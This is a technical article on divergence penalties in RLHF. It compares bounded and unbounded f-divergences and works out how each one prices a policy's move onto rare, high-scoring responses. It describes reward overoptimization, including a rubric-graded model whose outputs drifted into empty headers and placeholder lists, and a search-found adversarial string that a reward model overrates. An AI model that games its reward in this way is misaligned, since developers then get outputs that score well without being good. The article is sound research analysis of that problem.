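# Bounded and Unbounded Divergence Penalties in Preference Training, and the Cost of Low-Probability Responses

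## Reward models, reference policies and the divergence penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments about which responses are better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual method in three steps. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers until it follows instructions. Then they collect comparisons between pairs of responses and use them to fit a second network, the reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses that score highly.

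Researchers call the language model a policy, meaning a probability distribution π(y|x) over possible responses y to each prompt x. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before preference training. Developers usually maximize the score minus a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the reference policy. They measure this change with a divergence, a number that is zero when two distributions are identical and positive when they differ. Some divergences have a maximum value, while others can grow without limit, and this difference matters most for responses that the reference policy would almost never give.

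### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. To turn such marks into scores, developers need an assumption about how choices depend on quality, and the most common reward models use the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that the annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is

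P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give even odds, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. So the formula allows for a lot of noise when two responses are close in quality. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, drew 300,000 labels from it, and a third of them differed from the labels that a noiseless judge would have given.

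The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers adjust its weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)) over the dataset. This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change it, as Lambert points out. The comparisons therefore determine how the responses that annotators saw rank against each other. For a response unlike any of those, the score is the network's extrapolation.

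In the standard setup, annotators also compare only responses sampled from the reference policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that more data of this kind does not remove the limitation. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model converges to the best approximation of human preferences on the reference policy's responses. If the network cannot represent those preferences exactly, this is generally not the best approximation on the responses of a policy that has since changed. In a toy problem that used points in a plane instead of text, a small reward model ranked pairs from the initial policy accurately, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the policy changed, and the true reward rose at first and then fell.

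They also tested a fix on real language models, refitting the reward model during training with more weight on comparisons whose responses had become more likely under the current policy. On a summarization task with a one-billion-parameter model, a stronger reward model, used in place of human judges, scored the new summaries above those in the dataset 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% after ordinary training. The method also moves the reference policy forward at each stage, and in a single-run comparison this change alone produced about two thirds of the improvement, so not all of the gain comes from a more accurate reward model.

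*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed pairs may mislead when the policy's own outputs look different. This mismatch also arises in ordinary practice. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model after pretraining, used an existing open reward model instead of new human labels. It reports that the reward model had difficulty scoring responses consistently on one set of broader, more complex prompts.

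### Overoptimization

Reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring responses, so it tends to find ones that the reward model overrates. This leads to overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

Later work builds on the measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained proxy reward models on its labels. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose, roughly as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them (defined below), and then declined. At a given divergence, a KL penalty raised the proxy score the policy could reach but did not measurably raise the gold score.

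*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports the same curve, with overall performance rising at first and later declining, while responses steadily lose variety. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found it with a different kind of reward, given by a language model that grades each response against a written list of criteria. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on medical questions and had a stronger judge grade it on a separate benchmark every 20 steps. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. By the end, many responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists that met the structural criteria but added little content. The stronger judge is also a model and may be biased, but a fixed bias would shift its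 whole curve up or down, so it would not explain why its score fell while the training judge's rose.

More preference data raises the peak gold score, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, then picked the response each proxy scored highest from pools of up to 8,192. The peak gold score grew about as fast as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

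Overoptimization resembles overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. But an overoptimized policy gets better at producing what the reward model scores highly, even on new prompts. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to missing data: the policy can choose responses that the labelled set does not cover, so the learner cannot tell from that set how good they are. New human judgments of the policy's current responses would help, but they are expensive to gather.

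### The regularized objective and the density ratio

Without fresh labels, developers can still keep the policy near the region where the old labels apply. They choose the policy π that maximizes

E[r̂(x, y)] − β · D(π‖π_ref).

Here r̂ is the fitted reward model, the expectation runs over training prompts and the policy's own responses to them, D is a divergence averaged over the same prompts, and β is the penalty coefficient. The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from the reference toward the responses that the reward model scores highest. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) analyzed the exact optimum of this objective with a KL penalty and compared training on a flawed reward with training on the true one. The gap between the two outcomes grows with the size of the reward error and with 1/β.

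Every divergence that matters here depends on one quantity, the density ratio

ρ(x, y) = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x),

which is how many times likelier a response is under the new policy than under the reference. A ratio of 1 means no change. To build a divergence from it, take a convex function f with f(1) = 0, apply it to the density ratio of each response, and average the results using the reference policy's probabilities:

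D_f(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · f(ρ(x, y)).

This is an f-divergence. It is never negative, because the density ratio ρ averages 1 under the reference policy and, for a convex f, the average of f(ρ) is at least f of the average, which is f(1) = 0. The choice of f determines how steeply the penalty rises as a response becomes many times likelier than it was under the reference policy.

The KL divergence is the f-divergence with f(t) = t log t. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives C a probability of 1%, and training moves 15 percentage points of probability from B to C.

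| Response | π_ref | π | ρ | ρ log ρ | π_ref × ρ log ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.5 | −0.347 | −0.104 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.16 | 16 | 44.4 | 0.444 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | | | 0.340 |

The divergence is 0.340 nats. A nat is the unit of a natural logarithm, so halving a probability lowers its logarithm by 0.69 nats, and dividing it by ten lowers it by 2.3. B lost exactly as much probability as C gained, but C's term makes the sum positive because C started out so unlikely.

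Whether the shift improves the training objective depends on β. Ackermann and colleagues used 0.05 in many of their runs, and at that value the penalty for this shift is 0.017 reward points. If the reward model scores C one point above B, the shift raises the expected score by 0.15, almost nine times the penalty, so training will make the shift. If people would have preferred B, this is a small example of overoptimization.

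### How improbable an ordinary response is

Real responses are nothing like one in a hundred. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

log π(y|x) = Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)).

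If the typical token in a 300-token response had a probability of 0.5, the response's log-probability is 300 × log 0.5, or about −208 nats, which is a probability near 10^(−90). A normal answer can have a probability this low because there are so many ways to word it, so a low probability alone doesn't show that a response is odd. A stranger response of the same length, whose typical token had a probability of 0.05, has a log-probability of about −899 nats.

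Density ratios compound in the same way. If training raises each of those 5% tokens to 50%, the ratio is only 10 per token, but it is 10^300 for the whole response. Ackermann and colleagues refit their reward model using weights that are products of density ratios, and they raised these weights to the power 0.001 to keep them from varying wildly. That power would shrink even 10^300 to about 2.

Any single long response is very improbable, so it is often more useful to group responses into kinds, such as all answers that consist of headers and empty lists, and add up the probabilities within each kind. The three rows of the table can also represent three kinds. Grouping responses never raises an f-divergence, and it leaves the divergence unchanged if the policy keeps the reference's proportions within each kind.

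### The standard penalty

In 2026 the usual choice for D is still the KL divergence from the policy to the reference. Lambert describes it as the most popular form of regularization, used in most RLHF implementations, and observes that many alternatives were introduced with one model and dropped by the next. The KL divergence is also easy to compute. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training code typically subtracts β · (log π − log π_ref) at each token and adds the reward model's score at the end of the response. The token differences sum to the log of the density ratio for the whole response, and the average of that log over the policy's own samples is the KL divergence.

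The KL penalty is large when the policy puts substantial probability where the reference puts little. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes the extreme case, in which a response with zero probability under the reference must keep zero probability under the policy. In principle, language models never reach that case, because their last step, the softmax function, turns the network's outputs into probabilities that are all above zero. Every response therefore has some probability under the reference, and the density ratio and the penalty are always finite. Training weighs this penalty against the reward model's score, so if the reward model mistakenly gives a very high score to a response that the reference almost never produces, the penalty may not stop the policy from moving onto it.

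## What makes a divergence bounded, and what a rare response costs

How strongly a penalty discourages a rare response depends on the divergence it uses. Suppose a policy moves a tenth of its probability onto one response. Under total variation (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, the penalty is about 0.1 whether the reference policy gave that response once in a million samples or once in 10^90. Under KL, the penalty is 1.06 nats in the first case and 20.4 in the second, and it keeps growing as the response gets rarer. Two limits of the function f that defines each divergence account for this difference, and their sum is the largest value the divergence can take.

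### The price of a very large density ratio

Agrawal and Horel (2021), in *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics*, describe an f-divergence informally as an average cost of the likelihood ratio, which is another name for the density ratio ρ. For a response that the reference almost never gives, it is easier to rewrite the response's term using the new policy's probability instead of the reference's:

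π_ref · f(ρ) = π · f(ρ)/ρ.

The two sides are equal because π = ρ · π_ref. So f(ρ)/ρ is the penalty per unit of probability that the new policy places on the response. For KL this penalty is log ρ, which was log 16 = 2.77 for response C in the earlier example.

As ρ increases, this penalty, f(ρ)/ρ, levels off for some divergences and grows without bound for others. The slope of a convex function never decreases, so it has a limit, which may be infinite, and f(ρ)/ρ tends to the same limit. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) calls this limit the maximal slope; it is also called the slope at infinity, f'(∞). At a ratio of 100,000, the TV penalty is 0.50, which matches its limit to two decimals. The KL penalty is 11.5 at that ratio and 23 at a ratio of ten billion. Under chi-squared (χ²), the reference-average of (ρ − 1)², the penalty is about as large as the ratio itself.

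The slope of f at infinity, f'(∞), also determines the term for a response that the reference never gives, where the density ratio would require dividing by zero. Suppose the new policy gives a response probability p, and let its reference probability q shrink toward zero. The response's term is q · f(p/q), which equals p · f(t)/t with t = p/q. As q shrinks, t grows without bound and f(t)/t tends to f'(∞), so the term tends to p · f'(∞). Butucea, Delmas and colleagues (2026) use this argument in *Csiszár indices and interpolating copulas* to motivate the extra term in their general definition of an f-divergence.

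At the opposite extreme, a response that the new policy has stopped giving has a ratio of 0. It contributes π_ref · f(0), where f(0) is the limit of f(t) as t falls to zero. Putting the pieces together,

The divergence D_f(π‖π_ref) is the sum of three terms. The first is Σ π_ref · f(ρ), where ρ = π/π_ref and the sum is over responses to which both policies give positive probability. The second is f(0) times the total reference probability of the responses to which the new policy gives zero probability. The third is f'(∞) times the total probability under the new policy of the responses to which the reference gives zero probability.

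*f-Divergence Inequalities* (Sason and Verdú, 2015) gives the divergence in this form and cites *On Divergences and Informations in Statistics and Information Theory* (Liese and Vajda, 2006) for the general definition. *Hockey stick f-divergences* (2026) uses the same split. For language models the last two terms are idealizations, since no probability is exactly zero. But a probability of 10^(−90) is so close to zero that the limits, when finite, closely approximate the cost.

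### The maximum, and where each penalty gets it from

If the two policies share no responses, the sum over shared responses is zero and both remaining probabilities equal 1, so the divergence is f(0) + f'(∞). The divergence between two policies can never exceed this value, a result that Österreicher (2002), in *Csiszár's f-divergences*, credits to a 1972 paper by Igor Vajda.

Butucea and colleagues give a short proof. Take first a response that has become less likely, so that ρ lies between 0 and 1. A convex curve lies below the straight line joining two of its points, and the line from f(0) at t = 0 to f(1) = 0 at t = 1 gives

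f(ρ) ≤ (1 − ρ) · f(0).

For a response that has become more likely, the curve starts from f(1) = 0 and its slope never exceeds f'(∞), so

f(ρ) ≤ (ρ − 1) · f'(∞).

Now multiply both inequalities by π_ref and add them up over all responses. The quantities π_ref − π, summed over the responses that lost probability, come to the TV between the two policies. The quantities π − π_ref, summed over the responses that gained, come to the same number, because whatever some responses lose the others gain. Therefore

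D_f(π‖π_ref) ≤ [f(0) + f'(∞)] × TV(π, π_ref).

Because TV is at most 1, the inequality gives the maximum of a bounded divergence. It also implies that if a policy has moved 1% of its probability in total, any bounded divergence from the reference is at most 1% of its maximum, no matter where that probability went. For a divergence with no maximum, the bracket is infinite, so the inequality gives no information.

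The table below covers TV, χ² and four other divergences. Jensen–Shannon (JS) is KL(π‖M) + KL(π_ref‖M), where M is the average of the two policies. Squared Hellinger is the sum of (√π − √π_ref)² over all responses. Forward KL is KL(π_ref‖π), which reverses the order of the policies in the usual penalty. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) and *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) list f and its derivative for all of these except squared Hellinger. The limits follow from their formulas.

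| Divergence | f(t) | f'(t) | f(0) | f'(∞) | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV | ½ abs(t − 1) | −½ below 1, ½ above | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| JS | t log t − (t + 1) log((t + 1)/2) | log(2t/(t + 1)) | log 2 | log 2 | 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39 |
| Squared Hellinger | (√t − 1)² | 1 − 1/√t | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| KL | t log t | log t + 1 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ |
| Forward KL | −log t | −1/t | ∞ | 0 | ∞ |
| χ² | (t − 1)² | 2(t − 1) | 1 | ∞ | ∞ |

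Conventions differ by constant factors. Sason and Verdú leave out the ½ in TV, for example, so their version has a maximum of 2.

The f(0) and f'(∞) columns can mislead when read separately, because their values depend on how f is written. Adding c(t − 1) to f, for any constant c, lowers f(0) by c and raises f'(∞) by c, but leaves the divergence unchanged because ρ averages 1 under the reference policy. A policy that abandons responses therefore still incurs a KL penalty, despite the zero in the KL row, because their probability moves to other responses and the penalty appears there. Likewise, the zero in the forward KL row becomes a 1 with the equivalent choice f(t) = −log t + t − 1. Neither the sum of the two numbers nor whether each is finite depends on c.

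### Forward KL is unbounded but cheap for rare responses

Forward KL has no maximum, like KL and χ², but it does not guard against rare responses as they do. It is unbounded only because its f(0) is infinite, and f(0) applies to responses whose probability the policy has reduced to zero.

Swapping the two policies swaps two limits, f(0) and the slope of f at infinity. Butucea and colleagues show that D_f(π‖π_ref) equals the divergence with the policies reversed and f(t) replaced by t · f(1/t). As t falls to zero, t · f(1/t) tends to the slope of the original f at infinity. KL has an infinite slope at infinity, so its reversal has an infinite f(0). Likewise, KL's finite f(0) becomes the reversal's slope at infinity.

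A policy that never gives responses making up half of the reference's probability, and doubles the probability of the rest, has infinite forward KL, but its KL is log 2, or about 0.69, and its χ² is 1. The bounded divergences are 0.43 for JS, 0.50 for TV and 0.59 for squared Hellinger. A policy that keeps all of the reference's responses in the same proportions, but puts 10% of its probability on responses the reference never gives, has infinite KL and χ², while its forward KL is −log 0.9, or about 0.105.

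So a low forward KL doesn't limit how high KL can be. *On Pairs of f-divergences and their Joint Range* (2010) shows that the two can take any pair of positive values, or both be zero. For example, if the policy puts 1% of its probability on a response whose reference probability is e^(−10,000), forward KL is 0.01 and KL is about 100.

The χ² divergence behaves the same way when reversed. The reversed form, which averages (π − π_ref)²/π² under the new policy, also has no maximum, but it is finite, at about 0.11, for the policy that puts 10% of its probability on a new response.

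Whether a divergence limits the penalty for a rare response depends on whether its slope at infinity, f'(∞), is finite. Every bounded divergence has a finite slope at infinity, but so do some unbounded ones, so boundedness is sufficient to limit the penalty but not necessary.

### Raising one response from ε to m

The limits describe responses with a reference probability of exactly zero. Real ones have some small probability ε, and one can work out the cost for any ε. Suppose the new policy gives one response probability m and shrinks all the others in proportion. The density ratio is m/ε for the chosen response and (1 − m)/(1 − ε) for every other response, so

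cost = ε · f(m/ε) + (1 − ε) · f((1 − m)/(1 − ε)).

When the policy raises the probability of one response, scaling down all the others by the same factor keeps the divergence as small as possible, because grouping responses never raises an f-divergence. The formula also works when ε is the total reference probability of a kind of response, provided that the policy raises the probability of every response of that kind by the same factor.

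For five of the divergences the formula simplifies:

- TV: m − ε
- squared Hellinger: 2 − 2√(εm) − 2√((1 − ε)(1 − m))
- forward KL: ε log(ε/m) + (1 − ε) log((1 − ε)/(1 − m))
- KL: m log(m/ε) + (1 − m) log((1 − m)/(1 − ε))
- χ²: (m − ε)² / (ε(1 − ε))

When ε = 10^(−6) and m = 0.1, a response's probability rises from one in a million to one in ten. That response adds 0.1 × log(100,000) = 1.151 to the KL penalty, and the other responses subtract 0.095, for a total of 1.06. The χ² penalty is about 0.01/10^(−6), or 10,000. The other divergences are all near 0.1. The next table keeps m at 0.1 and varies ε.

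| Divergence | ε = 10^(−2) | ε = 10^(−6) | ε = 10^(−12) | ε = 10^(−90) | Limit as ε → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| JS | 0.045 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.049 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| Forward KL | 0.071 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| KL | 0.144 | 1.06 | 2.44 | 20.4 | ∞ |
| χ² | 0.82 | 10,000 | 10^10 | 10^88 | ∞ |

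In the first four rows the cost stops moving once the response is reasonably rare. As ε goes to zero, the chosen response's term tends to m · f'(∞) and the ratio for the others tends to 1 − m, so the cost tends to

f(1 − m) + m · f'(∞).

For any m below 1, this is finite exactly when f'(∞) is finite. These four penalties penalize a response with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference practically the same as one the reference would almost never produce, even if one is typical of the answers that annotators compared and the other is gibberish.

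Forward KL differs from the three bounded divergences only when m is near 1. Its limiting penalty is −log(1 − m), which is 0.69 at m = 0.5, 4.6 at m = 0.99 and infinite at m = 1. This growth comes entirely from taking probability away from the other responses, and would be the same if the chosen response had been fairly common to begin with.

The KL and χ² penalties both go to infinity as ε, the response's probability under the reference model, goes to zero, but at such different speeds that grouping them is a little misleading. If training raises the response's probability to m, the KL penalty for small ε is m · log(1/ε), minus a correction that never exceeds 0.69. Making the response ten times rarer under the reference model therefore adds 2.3m, or 0.23 nats when m is 0.1. The same change multiplies the χ² penalty by ten. The χ² penalty also depends on the square of m, so it penalizes small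 amounts of probability lightly. With ε at one in a million, raising the response's probability to 0.1% gives a χ² penalty of 1.0, and raising it to 10% gives a penalty ten thousand times as large.

### How large the slope is also matters

The hockey-stick divergence, named for the shape of f, is bounded and can be set to penalize only extreme ratios, but it protects against rare responses no better than TV. Sason and Verdú define it with f(t) = t − γ when t is above a threshold γ, and zero otherwise. With γ = 1,000, the earlier shift onto response C has no penalty, since no ratio went above 16. Raising a one-in-a-million response to 10% gives a ratio of 100,000, which is above the threshold, but the penalty is only m − γε = 0.099, slightly less than under TV. The slope of f at infinity is 1, and for a very rare response, changing the threshold barely changes the penalty.

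A bounded divergence can still penalize rare responses heavily if its slope at infinity is large. Wang and colleagues include a family of α-divergences that runs from KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1, and every member between these ends is bounded. Their formula gives f(0) = 1/(1 − α) and f'(∞) = 1/α, so the maximum is their sum, 1/(α(1 − α)). Squared Hellinger is half the member at α = ½.

At α = 0.01 the slope at infinity is 100. The penalty for the shift onto response C is 0.337 under this divergence and 0.340 under KL, so the two are close to interchangeable for ordinary changes. As a response's reference probability goes to zero, the penalty for raising its probability to 10% levels off at 10.0, a hundred times the limit under TV, while the KL penalty rises without limit. At α = 0.1 the limit is 1.0. A developer can therefore set the maximum penalty for a rare response anywhere, and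 there is no sharp break between KL and the bounded penalties.

A larger coefficient β would also increase the TV penalty for a rare response, but it would increase the penalty for every other change by the same factor.

### A string that a search algorithm found

One published example has numbers from a real reward model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, looked for token strings that an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, scores highly. They used an automated search called Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a faster version of a method for finding text that gets past a chatbot's safeguards. (Their main concern was how often reward models give extreme scores, and what KL can guarantee when they do.)

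The best string scored 2.2377. Its log-probability under the reference policy, Llama 2 7B-chat, was −1339.70 nats. That is a probability of about 10^(−582), so nobody would see the string by sampling from the model. If the string used all 133 tokens the search allowed, a typical token had a probability of about one in 24,000 given the tokens before it.

Kwa and colleagues then imagined a policy that matches the reference 99% of the time and gives this string the other 1%. The KL cost is about

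0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1339.70) = 13.35 nats.

(The paper prints a minus sign before 1339.70, but only a plus gives the stated result.) The TV cost is 0.01.

The reward gain contains a second error. The paper gives it as 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.02571, but the product is 0.0190. The printed total would be correct if the reference policy's average reward were −0.3329 instead of 0.3329, which seems the most likely explanation. The calculations below use 0.0190. Using 0.02571 would raise every threshold by about a third.

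Dividing the gain by the cost gives the value of β below which the move improves the training objective.

| Penalty | Cost of the move | Pays when β is below |
|---|---|---|
| χ² | 7 × 10^577 | 3 × 10^(−580) |
| KL | 13.35 | 0.0014 |
| Forward KL | 0.0101 | 1.9 |
| TV | 0.0100 | 1.9 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.0100 | 1.9 |
| JS | 0.0070 | 2.7 |

At β = 0.05, as in the earlier example, the KL penalty is 0.67 reward points, about 35 times the gain. The TV penalty at the same β is 0.0005 points, 1/38 of the gain.

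KL and TV have different scales, so it isn't quite fair to use the same β for both. A fairer comparison chooses each β so that an ordinary change gets the same penalty. The shift onto response C has a divergence of 0.340 under KL and 0.15 under TV, so a β of 0.113 for TV matches a β of 0.05 for KL. The TV penalty on the string is then 0.0011. Rescaling narrows the gap, but the penalty is still far too small, since the gain is 17 times as large.

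These thresholds hardly depend on the choice of 1%. Under TV, both the gain and the penalty are proportional to the probability placed on the string, so the threshold is exactly the string's 1.9-point reward advantage divided by a penalty of 1 per unit of probability moved. Under KL, the penalty is close to 1,340 per unit, even if the policy produces only this string. Because the penalty per unit barely changes with the amount moved, the choice of optimal policy is affected: if the gain exceeds the penalty at 1%, it usually does at 50% too.

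As Kwa and colleagues point out, a policy could get much more reward for the same 13.35 nats by sampling only from the highest-scoring fraction p of the reference's responses, keeping their relative probabilities. Every density ratio is then 1/p or 0, so the KL divergence is log(1/p). For 13.35 nats, p is about 1/630,000. A policy that gives the string 1% of the time therefore has the same KL divergence from the reference as one that always gives a response from that top fraction.

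TV penalizes these two policies very differently. Restricting the policy to one response in 630,000 moves nearly all of its probability, so the penalty is 0.999998, a hundred times the penalty for the string. JS and squared Hellinger are also near their maximum there, and forward KL is infinite because the policy gives zero probability to almost everything that the reference produces. These penalties are much larger for selecting narrowly among responses that the reference does produce than for adding a small share of something that it essentially never would.

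### KL on a finite set of responses

Strictly speaking, KL has a maximum in any system that a developer could build, because a model with a fixed vocabulary and a length limit has finitely many responses, all with positive probability. The KL divergence is largest when the policy puts all its probability on the response with the lowest probability under the reference. If that lowest probability is π_min, the maximum is log(1/π_min).

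This doesn't make KL any more like TV in practice, because the maximum is very large. Suppose a vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and every response is 300 tokens long. There are 32,000^300 possible responses, and their probabilities sum to 1, so at least one has a probability of 32,000^(−300) or less. The maximum is therefore at least 300 × log 32,000, or about 3,100 nats. A trained model spreads its probability very unevenly, so its maximum would be higher still.

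Sason and Verdú discuss a related bound for finite sets, which they credit to Csiszár and Talata. Under this bound, KL in nats is at most 4 · TV²/π_min, with TV measured from 0 to 1. They note that without some such restriction, two distributions can be arbitrarily close in TV and still have an arbitrarily high KL. But when π_min is 32,000^(−300), the bound is too large to be useful, and KL can still be many nats when TV is small.

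At β = 0.05, a maximum of 3,100 nats corresponds to a penalty of about 155 reward points. A lead of two points is already large in the Bradley–Terry model, so few reward models would produce differences near 155. A TV penalty at the same β can subtract at most 0.05 points.

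## Which policy each penalty selects, and when a rare response takes over

The cost of a single move shows whether that move improves the training objective. It doesn't show where the policy ends up when every response can gain or lose probability at once. For one prompt, the best policy maximizes

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π_ref(y) · f(ρ(y)),

where r is the reward model's score and the probabilities sum to 1. What happens to a high-scoring response that the reference almost never gives depends on the slope of f at infinity. If the slope is infinite, as with KL and χ², the response's share of the policy goes to zero as the response gets rarer. If the slope is finite, the response can take most of the policy however rare it was.

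### The condition for an optimal policy

Take the optimal policy and move a tiny amount of probability δ from one response to another. The expected score changes by δ times the difference between their scores. Adding δ to π(y) raises the density ratio ρ(y) by δ/π_ref(y), so it raises the term π_ref(y) · f(ρ(y)) by δ · f'(ρ(y)). At an optimum, no such move can help in either direction, so r(y) − β f'(ρ(y)) must have the same value for every response with positive probability. Call that value λ. Then

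r(y) = β · f'(ρ(y)) + λ.

A response with zero probability can only gain, so for it the condition is weaker: r(y) − λ is at most β · f'(0).

Belousov and Peters (2018), in *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement*, derive this condition for a general f, and Wang and colleagues apply it to language models. The constant λ depends on the prompt but not on the response. Adding 5 to every score for a prompt therefore raises λ by 5 and does not change the policy, as Wu and colleagues point out.

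Let u = (r(y) − λ)/β, how far the response's score lies above λ in units of β. The condition becomes f'(ρ) = u. We find the policy by solving this for ρ, then choosing λ so that the probabilities sum to 1.

For KL, f'(ρ) is log ρ + 1, so ρ = e^(u − 1). Written out with the scores, this is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the reference-average of e^(r/β). If one response scores β higher than another, its density ratio is e ≈ 2.7 times as large.

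For χ², f'(ρ) is 2(ρ − 1), so ρ = 1 + u/2, or zero where that would be negative. The ratio therefore rises linearly with the score until a low enough score gives a response zero probability. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) works through a case with two actions that score 1.1 and 0.8 and start at 50% each. With a penalty equal to 0.05 · χ² in the notation used here, the optimal policy always takes the better action. The penalty subtracts 0.05 from that action's score, so the objective is 1.05. KL with a coefficient of 0.1 would leave the worse action with a probability of 4.7%. Under χ², every response keeps some probability as long as 2β exceeds the difference between the average score and the worst one. Belousov and Peters give this condition in slightly different notation.

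For JS, f'(ρ) is log(2ρ/(ρ + 1)). Setting this equal to u gives 2ρ = e^u · (ρ + 1), and so

ρ = e^u / (2 − e^u).

The denominator reaches zero at u = log 2 ≈ 0.69. The ratio is about 10 for a response whose score is 0.6β above λ, and about 317 for one 0.69β above. At β log 2 above λ the ratio is infinite, whereas under KL it stays finite for any finite score.

| Divergence | Optimal density ratio | Upper limit on u |
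|---|---|---|
| KL | e^(u − 1) | none |
| χ² | 1 + u/2, or 0 if that is negative | none |
| JS | e^u / (2 − e^u) | log 2 |
| Squared Hellinger | 1/(1 − u)² | 1 |
| Forward KL | −1/u | 0 |

The last column is the slope at infinity, f'(∞), since f' can approach that value but never exceed it. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) lists equivalent solutions but uses a JS half as large, so its JS limit is half of log 2.

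### Total variation sends everything to one response

The derivative of the TV function is −½ below a ratio of 1 and ½ above it, so it has no inverse, but the optimal policy can be found directly. Each unit of probability moved adds β to the penalty, whichever response receives it. The best destination is therefore always the response with the highest score, and the move improves the objective exactly when that score exceeds the original response's score by more than β.

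The optimal policy under a TV penalty takes all the probability from responses that score more than β below the top and moves it to the top-scoring response, leaving the other responses at their reference probabilities. At a gap of exactly β, moving the probability and leaving it are equally good. Suppose the top-scoring response is a strange string, and 80% of the reference's probability lies on responses that score more than β below it. The policy moves that 80% to the string, however unlikely the string was under the reference.

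The same result appears in operations research, with loss in place of reward. There, an adversary picks the probabilities that maximize the average loss while staying near a nominal distribution. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, solves this problem when TV may not exceed a budget B. The worst average loss is B times the largest possible loss, plus 1 − B times the average loss over the worst 1 − B of the nominal distribution. The nominal probability of the largest loss does not appear in that formula. (In one sentence of the survey, the adversary takes probability from high-loss outcomes, but in the proof it takes probability from low-loss ones, as the formula requires.) The survey also covers a variant that rules out outcomes with a nominal probability of zero. That restriction wouldn't help with a language model, which gives every response some probability.

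### What happens as the top-scoring response gets rarer

Let one response score highest, hold all the scores fixed, and let its reference probability ε shrink toward zero.

Take first a smooth f whose slope at infinity is infinite. Density ratios average 1 under the reference, and the lowest-scoring response has the smallest ratio, so its ratio is at most 1. By the optimality condition, its score r_min then satisfies r_min − λ ≤ β f'(1), which keeps λ from falling too low. Applying the condition to the highest score, r_max, gives

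f'(ρ_top) − f'(1) ≤ (r_max − r_min)/β.

Because f' grows without limit and the right-hand side does not depend on ε, the inequality caps ρ_top at some fixed number K. The response's share of the policy is therefore at most K · ε, which goes to zero as ε does.

The cap is e^(range/β) for KL and 1 + range/(2β) for χ², where the range is r_max − r_min. At a range of 20β, the caps are 485 million and 11. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes the relevant difference. The χ² function is strongly convex, meaning its slope always rises at or above some constant positive rate, while the slope of the KL function, t log t, rises more and more slowly. For any function whose slope rises at a rate of at least a, the same inequality gives a cap of 1 + range/(aβ).

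Now suppose that the slope at infinity is finite. The top-scoring response's u cannot exceed f'(∞), so λ cannot fall below r_max − β f'(∞). Set λ at that lowest value and add up the probabilities of all the other responses. If they come to more than 1, the true λ must be higher, the top-scoring response has a finite ratio, and its share vanishes with ε as before. But if they come to less than 1, lowering λ further to make up the difference is impossible. The top-scoring response has to absorb what is left, and its ratio grows as fast as 1/ε in order to do so. Writing gap for the distance between a response's score and the top score, the share in the limit is

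1 − (the reference-average of the ratio at u = f'(∞) − gap/β), when this is positive.

For JS, putting u = log 2 − gap/β into the formula for ρ gives

share = 1 − (the reference-average of 1/(e^(gap/β) − 1)).

The same substitution gives averages of (β/gap)² for squared Hellinger and β/gap for forward KL.

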